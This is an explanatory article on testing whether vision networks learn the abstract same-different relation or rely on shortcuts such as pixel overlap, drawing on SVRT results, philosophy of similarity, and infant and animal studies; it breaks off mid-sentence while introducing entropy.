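# How to tell whether a vision network represents sameness or relies on pixel-level shortcuts

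## The same-different task and the question it raises

In the same-different task, a person, an animal or a computer program decides whether two objects are the same or different. Psychologists have long given versions of it to animals, and pigeons, ducklings and bees can all learn it. Computer vision researchers took it up because the right answer does not depend on what either object looks like on its own. Two identical triangles and two identical circles both count as "same", although the two pictures have little else in common. A program that answers correctly therefore seems to have learned a relation between objects, but it is hard to establish this from its answers.

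A computer program draws two wobbly, closed black curves with random shapes on a white square. An artificial neural network trained on thousands of such pictures correctly labels this one "same", since one curve is an exact copy of the other in a different place. The network may have compared the two outlines along their whole length. Or it may have detected only that each curve has three sharp corners, which would work nearly as well if different curves rarely have that much in common.

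The second possibility is plausible. In *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021) looked at the mistakes of a network that labelled more than 90% of such pictures correctly. In one pair of different curves that it labelled "same", each curve had three sharp corners. In another, each had two sharp corners and a larger arch. They suspect that a few rough local features are enough for the task, because the generating program copies a curve pixel by pixel for a "same" picture and draws a second curve from scratch for a "different" one. Two curves that roughly resemble each other are therefore nearly always identical. The mistakes fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a network that compared whole outlines imprecisely would presumably mislabel the same pairs.

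Another candidate is harder to classify. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) hypothesised that some networks learn "subtraction templates", filters with one positive and one negative region. If one object falls in each region, the filter subtracts one from the other, and identical objects cancel out. This compares the objects and works on objects that never appeared in training. But each template handles only one relative placement, so the network needs another for every new arrangement. Their evidence was indirect. When the objects were small squares of random black and white cells, making them larger made the task no harder to learn, whereas enlarging the image, which allows many more placements, often stopped the network from learning at all.

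### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

The random curves come from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret, Li and colleagues built to compare people and machines on abstract reasoning (*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, 2011). Each of its 23 problems has two categories of black-and-white images, 128 pixels on a side, and the task is to work out the rule that separates the categories. Because the shapes are random, nobody has seen them before, and a program can generate as many examples as an experimenter wants.

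In problem 1, each image contains two shapes, and in one category the two are the same up to translation, meaning that one would fit exactly over the other if it slid across the page without turning or changing size. In problem 21, the second shape can be a rotated and rescaled version of the first. Other problems concern only position, such as whether a small shape lies inside or outside a big one, or whether the largest of three shapes sits between the other two. Later researchers sorted the 23 problems into same-different problems and spatial-relation problems, and much of the argument since has been about the first group.

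People find problem 1 easy. Fleuret and colleagues showed twenty young adults one image at a time, asked them to guess its category and told them whether they were right. Participants succeeded if they gave seven correct answers in a row within 35 images. Nineteen of the twenty learned problem 1, after about three images on average.

Of the two machine learning methods Fleuret and colleagues tested in 2011, boosting did better. It combines many simple threshold tests on numbers measured from the image. When those numbers were counts of black pixels in rectangular areas, the program got 43% of problem 1 wrong after 10,000 training examples. Statistics about edges cut the error to 13%, and adding Fourier and wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its repeating patterns, brought it below 2%. The program has no step that picks out objects or compares them. So already in 2011, a method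 that few people would credit with a concept of sameness could solve problem 1 almost perfectly.

### How a network learns the task, and how researchers test it

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

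Neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The first layer takes in the image's pixel values, and the last layer outputs a score for "same" versus "different".

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight slightly to reduce the loss. Repeating this over thousands of labelled images usually makes the outputs match the labels. The labels are the only guidance the network gets, and no step specifies what "same" means or which property of the image the network should use to decide.

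A network can also match its training labels by memorising the images, so researchers freeze the weights and test it on new images. Accuracy is the share of those images that the network labels correctly. Half of them normally show identical objects, so guessing gives 50%, and a network that scores about 50% is "at chance". Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, made the test stricter by using new objects as well as new images. For each kind of object, they used 1,200 examples for training, 300 for choosing settings such as the size of the weight adjustments, and 100 for the final test. The last 100 are "held-out" objects, which never appeared in training on the task.

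Researchers train some networks from scratch, which means starting from random weights. Other networks first go through pretraining, a long round of training on a different task, and then fine-tuning, a shorter round on the task of interest that starts from the pretrained weights. Two kinds of pretraining recur in this field. In one, the network learns to name what is in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with labels such as "barn owl". In the other, CLIP, it learns to match images with their written captions.

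Pretraining can determine whether a network learns the same-different task. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on random closed curves much like those of the SVRT. Trained from scratch, it stayed at chance on held-out curves, but with CLIP pretraining the same architecture reached 97.7%. A failure from scratch is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can represent. The pretrained network's success is also hard to interpret, because whatever it uses to compare curves may depend heavily on photographs and captions that nobody chose for this task.

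ResNet-50 is a convolutional network (CNN). A CNN applies small learned filters across the whole image, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. The network combines information from two distant objects only in these later layers, after condensing the information about each. A vision transformer (ViT) instead divides the image into patches. At every layer, an operation called self-attention lets each patch take in information from every other patch, so a ViT can combine information from distant objects starting in the first layer.

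Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this may be an advantage for a task about relations. Their ViT consistently beat the ResNet-50 after pretraining. The ViT had nearly four times as many weights, but size is probably not the explanation, because a similar gap appeared against a convolutional network slightly larger than the ViT. When trained from scratch, though, the ViT was at chance on the curves too.

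The last distinction is between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. In an in-distribution test, researchers make the test images the same way as the training images, so a network trained on random curves is tested on new random curves. In an out-of-distribution test, they make the test images differently, so the same network might have to judge handwritten characters or photographs of household objects. Curves, characters and photographs are different object families, each a set of objects made or collected in one way. The relation is the same across families, but nearly everything else about the images changes.

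### One set of scores, opposite readings

Early CNNs did badly on the same-different problems of the SVRT. In *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), Kim, Ricci and Serre tested networks of up to six layers and concluded that abstract visual reasoning probably needs feedback mechanisms that these networks lack, such as attention and working memory. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Funke, Borowski and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each of the 23 problems and got high accuracy on all of them. They inferred that feedback is not strictly necessary, but warned that the result might not carry over to other datasets. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), Puebla and Bowers did not dispute the scores, but objected that the test images came from the same generating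 process as the training images, which leaves relational reasoning untested. After trying other kinds of shape, they concluded that the relation is beyond current CNNs. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept but advised against concluding that CNNs in general cannot learn it. Adam Santoro of DeepMind made a similar point in Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), saying that "absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence."

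The scores on problem 1 show why no single score could settle the question. Stabinger and colleagues collected most of these scores from the original papers, sometimes reading values off published graphs. They had tested two early CNNs, LeNet and GoogLeNet, themselves.

| System | Pretrained on ImageNet | Training images | Accuracy on problem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting with spectral features (Fleuret and colleagues) | No | 10,000 | 98% |
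| LeNet (Stabinger and colleagues) | No | Tens of thousands | 57% |
| GoogLeNet (Stabinger and colleagues) | Yes | Tens of thousands | 50% |
| Best of nine small CNNs (Ricci and colleagues) | No | 1 million | 62% |
| ResNet-50 (Funke and colleagues) | Yes | 100 | 59% |
| ResNet-50 (Funke and colleagues) | Yes | 1,000 | 88% |
| ResNet-50 (Funke and colleagues) | Yes | 28,000 | 100% |
| People (Fleuret and colleagues) | – | About 3 | 98% (estimate) |

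The 2011 program beats every CNN in the table except the ResNet-50 with the most training images. GoogLeNet performed at chance despite ImageNet pretraining, so pretraining does not guarantee success. Funke and colleagues point out that human participants have a lifetime of visual experience, so a comparison by number of examples is unfair, even though people seem to learn the relation far more efficiently (last row).

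Even the low scores depend on the training method. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained small CNNs like those of 2018 on ten versions of the task, each with its own kind of shape. Ordinary training, which finds one set of weights φ that minimises the summed loss over all versions, Σ Lₜ(φ), left the networks close to chance on most versions. Meta-learning finds starting weights θ that do well on each version after a small adjustment to that version. It minimises Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)), where α sets the size of the adjustment. With meta-learning on the same images and the same architecture, the six-layer network scored almost perfectly on new images of all ten kinds, while the two-layer network mostly stayed at chance. The six-layer network's earlier failures therefore reflected the training method rather than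 a limit of the architecture.

### Shortcuts

A high score is similarly ambiguous, because the network may have learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels. The network could therefore classify the training images by shape, location or number of white pixels.

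All three also pass an in-distribution test, because new images made in the same way keep the same regularities. Separating them requires breaking a regularity on purpose. Varying the sizes at random would make the pixel count unreliable. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training images favoured shape over the alternatives. The outcome also depended on the architecture. This network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a CNN would have prevented it from using the location shortcut.

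In the same-different task, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the images tested but does not capture the relation the test is meant to measure. Matching corners would be an example. Whether the subtraction template also counts as a shortcut depends on what "abstract" sameness requires.

Finding a possible shortcut does not show that a network uses it. Funke and colleagues found this with a related task, telling images with a closed outline from images with an open one. People are thought to do this by following the line around. A ResNet-50 reached 99.95% on new images of the training kind, then fell almost to chance on several variants with a different line width or colour. To see whether the task could be solved without following the line, they trained a second network, BagNet-33, which sees only patches 33 pixels wide and adds up the evidence from each. It still got close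 to 90%. Its main clue was a loose end on a short piece of line, which in the training images occurred only in open outlines. But when they added distracting lines with short segments, which hide that clue, BagNet-33 failed and the ResNet-50 did not, so the ResNet-50 was apparently relying on something other than the loose ends.

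## What makes sameness an abstract relation

Whether a network is right to label two images "same" depends on the respect of comparison, the property that two things must share to count as the same. This property could be exact pixels, shape, colour, individual object or category, and different choices can give opposite answers. Two photographs of one mug from different angles show the same object but have very different pixels. If a second mug of the same design replaces the first, a photograph from the original angle may match the first picture almost pixel for pixel, even though it shows a different object.

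### The same in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", argued that calling two things similar without saying how is as incomplete as saying that something is on the left. Which suitcases at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A passer-by may compare them by shape and colour, whereas the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination.

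Counting shared properties can show that one pair of objects is more alike than another only if someone first chooses which properties matter. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, such as the class of red things. If the world contains only a, b and c, then a and b belong together to exactly two classes, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. Each of the other pairs also shares exactly two classes. In a world of n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

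Sameness in a respect is stricter than similarity. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair of discs shares a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Sameness cannot work like this. If a has the same colour as b, and b has the same colour as c, then a has the same colour as c. This follows if we write sameness with a function f that gives each object's value in the chosen respect:

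x and y are the same in respect f exactly when f(x) = f(y)

Goodman also observes that naming the shared property makes the word "similar" redundant, since two things that are similar in being red are both red. "The same colour" is not redundant, because it covers two red things, two blue things and two things in a colour without a name. A system with one detector for "both red" and another for "both blue" would lack this generality.

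Because f isn't limited to appearances, sameness can also mean sameness of kind, in which a cat standing up and a cat lying down count as the same. *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership* (Zhu, 2025) tested this relation in children. They saw a card with two animals and chose which of two other cards went with it. If the first card showed two cats, the right choice might be two frogs rather than a dog and a cow. Four-year-olds were at chance (52%). When the training included noun labels, four-year-olds got 76% of the test trials right and five-year-olds 82%, though three-year-olds stayed at chance. With unfamiliar kinds, nouns again helped and adjectives did not, which suggests that the nouns drew the children's attention to kind. An exact pixel comparison could not solve this task, because the two pictures on a card were never identical.

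### What survives every reshuffle

Once f has supplied the colour, shape or kind, all that remains is to check whether two values are equal. The logician Alfred Tarski (1986), in *What are Logical Notions?*, proposed a criterion that shows how little content this last step has. He suggested that a notion is "logical" if it stays unchanged under every one-to-one transformation of the world onto itself. For a finite set of objects, such a transformation is a permutation, or reshuffle. Each object moves to some object's place (possibly its own), and no two objects end up in the same place. A relation R is invariant if, for every permutation π and all objects x and y,

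R(x, y) holds exactly when R(π(x), π(y)) holds.

Three objects are enough to see what this rules out. They form nine ordered pairs:

- three identical pairs: (a, a), (b, b), (c, c)
- six non-identical pairs: (a, b), (b, a), (a, c), (c, a), (b, c), (c, b)

A reshuffle always takes an identical pair to an identical pair, because an object can move to only one place. It always takes a non-identical pair to a non-identical pair, because two objects can't move to the same place. Within each group, however, some reshuffle takes any pair to any other. Three objects have six permutations, and each takes (a, b) to a different one of the six non-identical pairs. So an invariant relation that includes (a, b) must include all six, and one that includes (a, a) must include all three identical pairs. This leaves only two yes-or-no choices:

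| Includes the identical pairs | Includes the non-identical pairs | Resulting relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Universal: holds between any two objects |
| No | No | Empty: never holds |
| Yes | No | Identity |
| No | Yes | Non-identity |

Only these four of the 2⁹ = 512 possible relations on three objects are invariant. The universal and empty relations are trivial because they don't distinguish between pairs. Adding objects makes the two groups bigger but doesn't create a third, so the result holds for any domain of at least two objects. *The Mystery of the Fifth Logical Notion* (Beziau, 2020) gives an example of a relation on two objects that isn't invariant. It holds only from the first object to the second and from the second to itself, so swapping the objects produces a different relation.

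"Has the same colour as" also fails. If a and b are red and c is blue, swapping b and c turns a pair that matches in colour into one that doesn't. Equality between the colours themselves does meet the criterion, and everything specific to colour is in f.

Tarski took the idea from the mathematician Felix Klein, who classified geometries by the transformations they allow. Euclidean geometry allows uniform enlargement, so any two line segments count as "the same". Affine geometry also allows stretching in one direction, which makes any two triangles the same, and in topology a polygon is the same as a circle. The more transformations a geometry allows, the more things count as the same. Problems 1 and 21 of the SVRT also differ in the transformations they allow, since only problem 21 treats rotated and resized curves as the same. Learning problem 1 does not require a network to ignore rotation,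 so failure on rotated curves would not show that the network cannot compare.

The criterion describes a relation, which for Tarski's purposes is a collection of pairs. It does not describe how a brain or a program works out which pairs belong to the collection. Listing the nine pairs above and marking three of them "same" would completely specify identity on three objects.

### Scope, tolerance and explicitness

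Calling a system's representation of sameness "abstract" can therefore mean several things that the criterion doesn't distinguish. Three demands in particular often run together.

Scope is the range of objects for which the system's rule gives the right answer. A rule has full scope if it works for any pair of objects, including held-out objects and object families absent from the training data.

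Tolerance means that the answer stays the same when something irrelevant to the chosen respect changes. For example, camera angle and lighting should make no difference when judging whether two images show the same individual object. Both matter when the images must match pixel for pixel, so that comparison leaves no room for tolerance.

Explicitness means that the system can use the verdict "same" in further processing. It could count the matching pairs on a page, or compare its verdict on one pair with its verdict on another, as relational match-to-sample requires.

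A system can meet one demand and fail another. A program that can name fifty household objects from any angle, and answers "same" when two names match, is very tolerant of changes in viewpoint, but its scope is limited to those fifty objects. A system can also have broad scope without comparing one item with another. *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization* (2021) reviews evidence that pigeons sort new arrays of pictures into "same" and "different" by how much visual variety each array contains.

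Infants' representation of sameness may have wide scope without being explicit. Hochmann (2022), in *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, played sequences of syllables to 192 infants aged 10 to 12 months and measured their pupils, which widen when something is unexpected. In the first experiment, most sequences repeated one syllable, as in "ba ba ba ba", and about a quarter ended with a different one, as in "lo lo lo me". A control group heard both types equally often, so Hochmann could separate surprise at a broken pattern from a reaction to the change of sound. The infants came to expect repetition even though the syllables varied from trial to trial. But they did this with four syllables and not with five or six, and they failed when the sequences varied in length, which required them to learn "all the same" rather than "four the same".

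Hochmann concludes that infants build the relation from repeated representations of the individual items and have no separate representation of "same". This would explain why infants can respond correctly to new pairs of identical objects years before children can match one "same" pair to another. The matching failures alone would be weaker evidence, because they may have another explanation. Kroupin and Carey (2021) review training studies in which four-year-olds and several animal species learned to match relations, and argue that failures can reflect what a learner expects to matter in the task. Such expectations are harder to use as an explanation for the effect of the number of syllables.

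### The bitmap subtractor

One program that tests these demands takes two bitmaps (grids of pixel values) of equal size and subtracts one from the other. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of pixel i, it computes

D = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|

and answers "same" if D is zero. It seems about as far from a concept as a program can get. Yet its scope is complete for bitmaps of that size, including pictures of random noise that nobody has ever seen. It also passes Tarski's test. Replace every possible bitmap by another, according to any one-to-one scheme, and pairs with D = 0 will still have D = 0, while all other pairs will still have some other value.

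This holds only for the exact version. In practice a programmer would probably answer "same" whenever D is below some threshold, to allow for image noise. A one-to-one replacement can turn a tiny D into a huge one, so the verdict is no longer invariant. Unlike sameness, the verdict is also no longer transitive. As with Goodman's discs, A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart.

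The subtractor tolerates small shifts poorly. If a checkerboard with one-pixel squares moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes from black to white or back. Someone must also cut out the two objects and line them up before the program can compare them. Ricci and colleagues hypothesised subtraction templates that would avoid this preparation, but each template would work for only one arrangement of the objects.

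Whether the verdict is explicit depends on what else the program is connected to. Hochmann, Mody and Carey (2016), in *Infants' Representations of Same and Different in Match- and Non-Match-to-Sample*, similarly argue that animals and infants must use some process of matching to recognize things and sense that they are familiar, but that this doesn't require a representation that means "same" and can guide action or enter into an inference. A video compressor may also subtract each frame from the previous one and skip the parts that match, without ever storing a judgement that two things are the same.

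The subtractor may be a shortcut, or it may compute a genuine but narrow relation. One reason to think the relation is genuine is that the subtractor applies one rule to every pair, and its answer depends on whether the bitmaps are equal. The exact subtractor is therefore never wrong about equality, whereas a program that matches corners will misjudge some pairs because matching corners only tend to accompany equality.

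Subtracting one image from the other can be considered a shortcut if the test is meant to show whether a network represents sameness of shape. When the "same" pairs are pixel-by-pixel copies, subtraction gives the right answers only because of how the images were made. It would fail if one of the curves were rotated by ten degrees, even though the shapes would still be the same.

Both arguments are sound because they assume tests of different relations. On problem 1 as Fleuret and colleagues defined it, a program that slid one curve over the other and subtracted at every position would compute the right relation. The same program becomes a shortcut when someone cites its score on problem 1 as evidence about sameness of shape in general. Anyone who calls a network's solution a shortcut therefore has to say in what respect the test meant two things to be the same.

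### The lookup table

The second program uses a table that stores the right answer for every ordered pair from a closed set of 100 pictures. The table has 10,000 entries, of which 100 are "same". These answers specify identity on the set, so they pass Tarski's criterion, as the subtractor's do. The program could also be tolerant if the pictures were photographs of five mugs from twenty angles each and the entries recorded which ones showed the same mug. Another program could use its answers.

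But the table has no entry for a 101st picture. It also contains no single rule, so changing the answer for one pair would not change any other answer. Nobody could extend the table to all possible pictures either, because there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ black-and-white images of the size used in the SVRT, a number with almost 5,000 digits.

Psychologists have long worried that animals and infants might rely on a table like this. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1950 that pigeons which seem to match by sameness have learned chains of if-then rules. Hochmann and colleagues point out that infants in an earlier study, which used only four symbols, could have succeeded with four such rules ("if the sample is a heart, choose the heart", and so on). They therefore showed 14-month-olds 18 symbols over 36 trials. In each trial, three cards appeared, and then one of the two outer cards started to spin.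 The spinning card always matched the middle one for half of the infants and never matched it for the other half. Each symbol was on the spinning card only twice, which gave infants little opportunity to learn 18 separate rules, yet both groups learned to look at the correct card before it moved. In a second experiment, infants applied what they had learned to new symbols.

Testing with new items does not completely rule out a lookup table, because a system might treat a new item like the most similar old one. In *Sameness may be a natural concept that does not require learning*, Zentall (2021) concludes that pigeons learn more than the stimulus-response chains Skinner described. He cautions, however, that pigeons trained with many stimuli may transfer better because some of the test stimuli resemble ones from training.

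*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) finds that how simple fully connected networks learn to judge sameness depends on how much their internal representations change during training. Networks whose representations change a lot learn the task from few examples and are largely insensitive to irrelevant visual details, whereas those whose representations change little need exhaustive training and remain sensitive to such details. The paper also includes a hand-built solution, which confirms that this kind of network can solve the task.

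### Whether "different" is more than "not the same"

In Tarski's scheme, identity and non-identity have equal status, since each consists of exactly the pairs that the other leaves out. But a mind or a network need not represent them equally. Hochmann has argued, including in a 2021 review, that people understand "different" by negating "same", which would explain why children grasp "same" first.

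The card experiments support this. Hochmann and colleagues found that infants in the non-matching condition learned to avoid the matching card, but apparently did not learn to seek a different one. *Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference* (Ichien, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes similar behavior in adults, in a version with three boxes. Some participants had to choose which of two objects differed from the middle one, while one of the two stayed covered. They were slower and less accurate when the uncovered object was the different one than when it was the matching one. This makes sense if they were searching for the match in order to reject it.

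*Asymmetry in similarity and difference judgments results from asymmetry in the complexity* (Ichien, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 184 students. Some judged which of two options was more similar to a standard, and others judged which was more different. When the answer depended on a relation, such as a shared pattern of repeated shapes, students judging similarity were right 81% of the time and those judging difference 69%. When it depended on simple features, both groups were right 84% of the time.

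Other findings suggest otherwise. De la Cruz-Pavía and Gervain (2020) report that recent brain-imaging studies found that infants distinctly encode difference in speech by six months of age. Bianchi and Burro (2023), in *The Perception of Similarity, Difference and Opposition*, found that people's ratings of similarity and difference were strictly inverse for pairs of simple figures. This last result may not conflict with the students' results, which also showed no gap for simple features.

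Because of the asymmetry, a network with two possible labels could output "different" whenever it detects no match. A high score on different pairs would then show that the network detects sameness reliably, but not that it represents difference.

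## Low-level properties that separate same from different pairs

A network can score well without comparing the shapes of objects if it measures any other property that usually matches in identical pairs and usually differs in other pairs. The rules below all work on some set of images, but each misclassifies particular kinds of pairs, so an experimenter can test for a suspected rule by constructing pairs that it would get wrong.

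### Memorised images and items

The crudest rule is to store the training examples with their labels. A network that stored whole images would fail if an object moved. One that stored pairs of items, like the lookup table of 100 pictures, could handle new positions but would fail on held-out objects. Tartaglini and colleagues interpret earlier studies as showing that CNNs trained from scratch tend to memorise.

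Some animals also seem to solve same-different tasks without learning a general concept of sameness. In a 1983 experiment that Young and Wasserman describe in *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays*, pigeons pecked one key for two circles or two pluses and another key for a circle with a plus. They averaged 87% correct after 2,208 trials, but only 59% when colours replaced the shapes. In *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish* (2015), Newport, Wallis and Siebeck trained fish to spit water at either the matching or the non-matching pair on a screen. The pairs came from six shapes, which allow only 6 identical pairs and 15 different ones. One of the five fish passed the training, then scored 53% on six new shapes. The same fish never passed when trained with 60 shapes, which allow 1,770 different pairs.

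Animals can also memorize particular items while learning the relation among them. Gibson and Wasserman (2003) gave pigeons displays in which both the items and their relation predicted the right answer. The birds learned both, although the items influenced their choices more.

Ricci and colleagues found that larger patterns made same-different tasks no harder for their CNNs to learn. This counts against the networks having memorised individual items, although Ricci and colleagues describe the networks' solution as rote memorisation. Going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 cells raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion, and each network saw only 20 million training images. If the networks memorised anything, it was probably the arrangements of items in the image, as the subtraction-template hypothesis predicts.

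A more exact test compares a network with an ideal memoriser, an observer that assumes every object comes from the training set. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, William Tong and Cengiz Pehlevan add random noise to each object and calculate the best accuracy this memoriser could reach. A network that beats that accuracy on new objects must be doing more than remembering. With enough training objects, the networks whose internal representations changed most came close to the best possible accuracy for an observer that expects new objects. The others levelled off at a lower accuracy, but they also tended to beat the memoriser when there was more noise.

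### Pixel overlap

Pixel overlap is the share of pixels that agree when one object lies over the other. Suppose each object is an 8 × 8 pattern in which a coin flip makes every cell black or white. In a pair of different patterns, each of the 64 cells agrees with probability ½, so the number of agreements has

mean = 64 × ½ = 32, standard deviation = √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4

Identical patterns agree on all 64 cells, while unrelated patterns agree on 32 on average. A program could answer "same" whenever at least 48 cells agree, which is halfway between the two. Unrelated patterns reach this threshold only about once in 26,000 pairs. The rule also works on patterns the program has never seen, so testing it on held-out patterns would not expose the shortcut.

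A threshold on the number of matching cells separates same from different pairs less reliably when the patterns are smaller. Ricci and colleagues mostly used patterns of 4 × 4 cells when they varied the size of the image. The equivalent rule there, which requires at least 12 of the 16 cells to agree, would accept about 4% of different pairs. Line drawings are also harder to separate this way because most of their pixels are background. If black lines cover 5% of each of two unrelated drawings, about 90% of the pixels agree anyway (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). All of these figures are calculated from the way the images are made, not measured on a network.

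Near-copies and rotated copies both reveal that the program relies on counting agreements between cells. If three cells of a copy are flipped, it still agrees with the original on 61 cells, and the program outputs "same". After a quarter turn, every cell lies over a different cell of the original, so the number of agreements again averages 32 with a standard deviation of 4, and the program can't distinguish a rotated copy from an unrelated pattern. Raising the threshold to 64 would make the program reject near-copies, but it still wouldn't recognize rotated copies.

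Classifying rotated copies as different is correct in problem 1 of the SVRT, but *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) holds that sameness in these tasks should depend on the abstract visual concepts that the objects show, not on pixel-to-pixel similarity.

### Patches, colour and texture

A rule can also work by comparing only a small part of each object. In the 8 × 8 patterns, the top left cell always matches in identical pairs and matches in half of the different pairs, so a program that compares only that cell gets 75% of a balanced test right. If it compares the 2 × 2 patch in that corner, different pairs match only one time in 16, and accuracy rises to 97% even though the program ignores 60 of the 64 cells. The same reasoning lies behind the suspicion that a network could judge random curves by a few corners.

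An experimenter can expose a patch rule by changing one object only outside the patch. Nobody knows in advance where the patch is, so it makes sense to start with identical objects and vary the location of the change across trials. A network that compares whole objects should detect the change wherever it is.

Other rules ignore position. A network might compare the two objects' average colour or their texture, meaning the small patterns that occur often in each. For black-and-white patterns, the simplest such rule is to compare the number of black cells. Two unrelated 8 × 8 patterns have equal counts only about 7% of the time, so answering "same" only when the counts match is right 96% of the time overall. The rule also works for rotated copies, since turning a pattern doesn't change how many cells are black. A researcher who tested only with rotation could easily mistake it for a tolerant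 representation of shape. Shuffling the cells of one pattern reveals the problem, because a network that uses this rule will still call the pair the same. For coloured objects, the equivalent test uses a pair that matches in colour but not in shape. Researchers have run such cue-conflict tests on trained networks.

For random 8 × 8 patterns, with half of the pairs identical, calculation gives these accuracies:

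| Rule for answering "same" | Accuracy on new random pairs | Pairs labelled "same" although they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The top left cell agrees | 75% | Any two patterns that share that cell |
| The top left 2 × 2 patch agrees | 97% | A copy altered only outside the patch |
| The numbers of black cells are equal | 96% | A copy with its cells shuffled |
| At least 48 cells agree | Over 99.99% | A copy with up to 16 cells flipped |
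| All 64 cells agree | Practically 100% | None |

Four of the five rules score at least 96%, although one leaves out most of the object and another uses no information about position. They can score this high because two random patterns differ in nearly every respect, so almost any measurement will tell them apart. Different pairs are much more informative when the two objects closely resemble each other.

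### A single total for the whole input

A rule can separate same from different pairs without treating the input as two objects. In Tong and Pehlevan's simplest version of the task, an object is a list of d random numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The network receives two such lists, z₁ and z₂, one after the other.

Suppose a program just adds up all 2d numbers and calls the result S. The numbers in one list sum to a total with variance d × 1/d = 1. In a different pair, S is the sum of two independent totals, so their variances add. In an identical pair, S is twice a single total, and doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four:

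different pairs: Var(S) = 1 + 1 = 2
identical pairs: Var(S) = 2² × 1 = 4

Tong and Pehlevan give this factor of two as an example of a statistic that might let a network learn the task without representing sameness. Under the same assumptions, S is centred on zero for both kinds of pair, but identical pairs give values far from zero more often. The best single threshold is to answer "same" when S is above 1.67 or below −1.67. This gets 41% of identical pairs and 76% of different pairs right, or 58% overall. The rule never compares the two objects, and S alone isn't enough to work out how much each object contributed.

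A 58% score may not look worrying, but many weak totals can add up to a strong one. Before adding, the program could flip the sign of the numbers in certain positions, using the same positions in both lists. With d = 64, it is possible to choose 64 sign patterns that are all at right angles to one another. Each of them gives a total exactly as uninformative as S. But if the program squares the 64 totals and averages them, the result is the squared length of z₁ + z₂, which expands as follows:

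|z₁ + z₂|² = |z₁|² + |z₂|² + 2 z₁·z₂

The last term contains the dot product z₁·z₂, which measures overlap by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If black cells count as +1 and white cells as −1, the dot product of two 8 × 8 patterns is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. For the random lists, |z₁|² and |z₂|² are each about 1 in any pair, while 2 z₁·z₂ is about 2 for identical pairs and about 0 for different ones, so the squared length is about 4 for identical pairs and about 2 for different ones. At d = 64, a threshold of 2.77 classifies about 97% of pairs correctly. This figure, like the 58%, is derived mathematically rather than measured in an experiment.

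So a program that only adds, squares and averages over the whole input computes an overlap between the two objects, although no step in it looks like a comparison. Picking one of the 64 totals as the point where the statistic becomes a comparison would be arbitrary. The squared length also depends on how large the numbers are. Doubling every number in a pair of different objects raises it from about 2 to about 8, so the program outputs "same". Halving every number in a pair of identical objects lowers it from about 4 to about 1, so the program outputs "different". A change of contrast would therefore expose this rule, even though contrast doesn't affect whether two objects match.

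The reverse can also happen, when something that looks like a comparison covers very little of the objects. Tong and Pehlevan's hand-built network has four hidden neurons. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the numbers in the two lists, it computes

f = |s₁ + s₂| − ρ |s₁ − s₂|

and answers "same" when f is positive. For identical objects s₁ − s₂ is zero, so the answer is always right. For different objects it is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and above 99% for ρ = 100. The network does subtract one object from the other, but only after reducing each to a single sum. Shuffling the numbers in one list leaves its sum unchanged, and the network would label the shuffled copy "same". A trained network with many neurons compares many differently weighted sums and is presumably much harder to fool in this way.

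### How varied the display is

Displays with many items can be classified as same or different by how varied the items are. In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman trained four pigeons to peck one button when a display contained 16 copies of one computer icon and another button when it contained 16 different icons. After 4,800 trials, the birds were right 93% of the time. They were right 79% of the time with icons they had never seen, well above the score of the pigeons shown circles and pluses.

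The birds' responses to mixed displays, in which some icons repeated and others didn't, cast doubt on whether the birds had a concept of sameness. The more varied the mixture, the more often they pecked the button for "different".

Young and Wasserman measured variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If pᵢ is the share of the items that belong to type i, then

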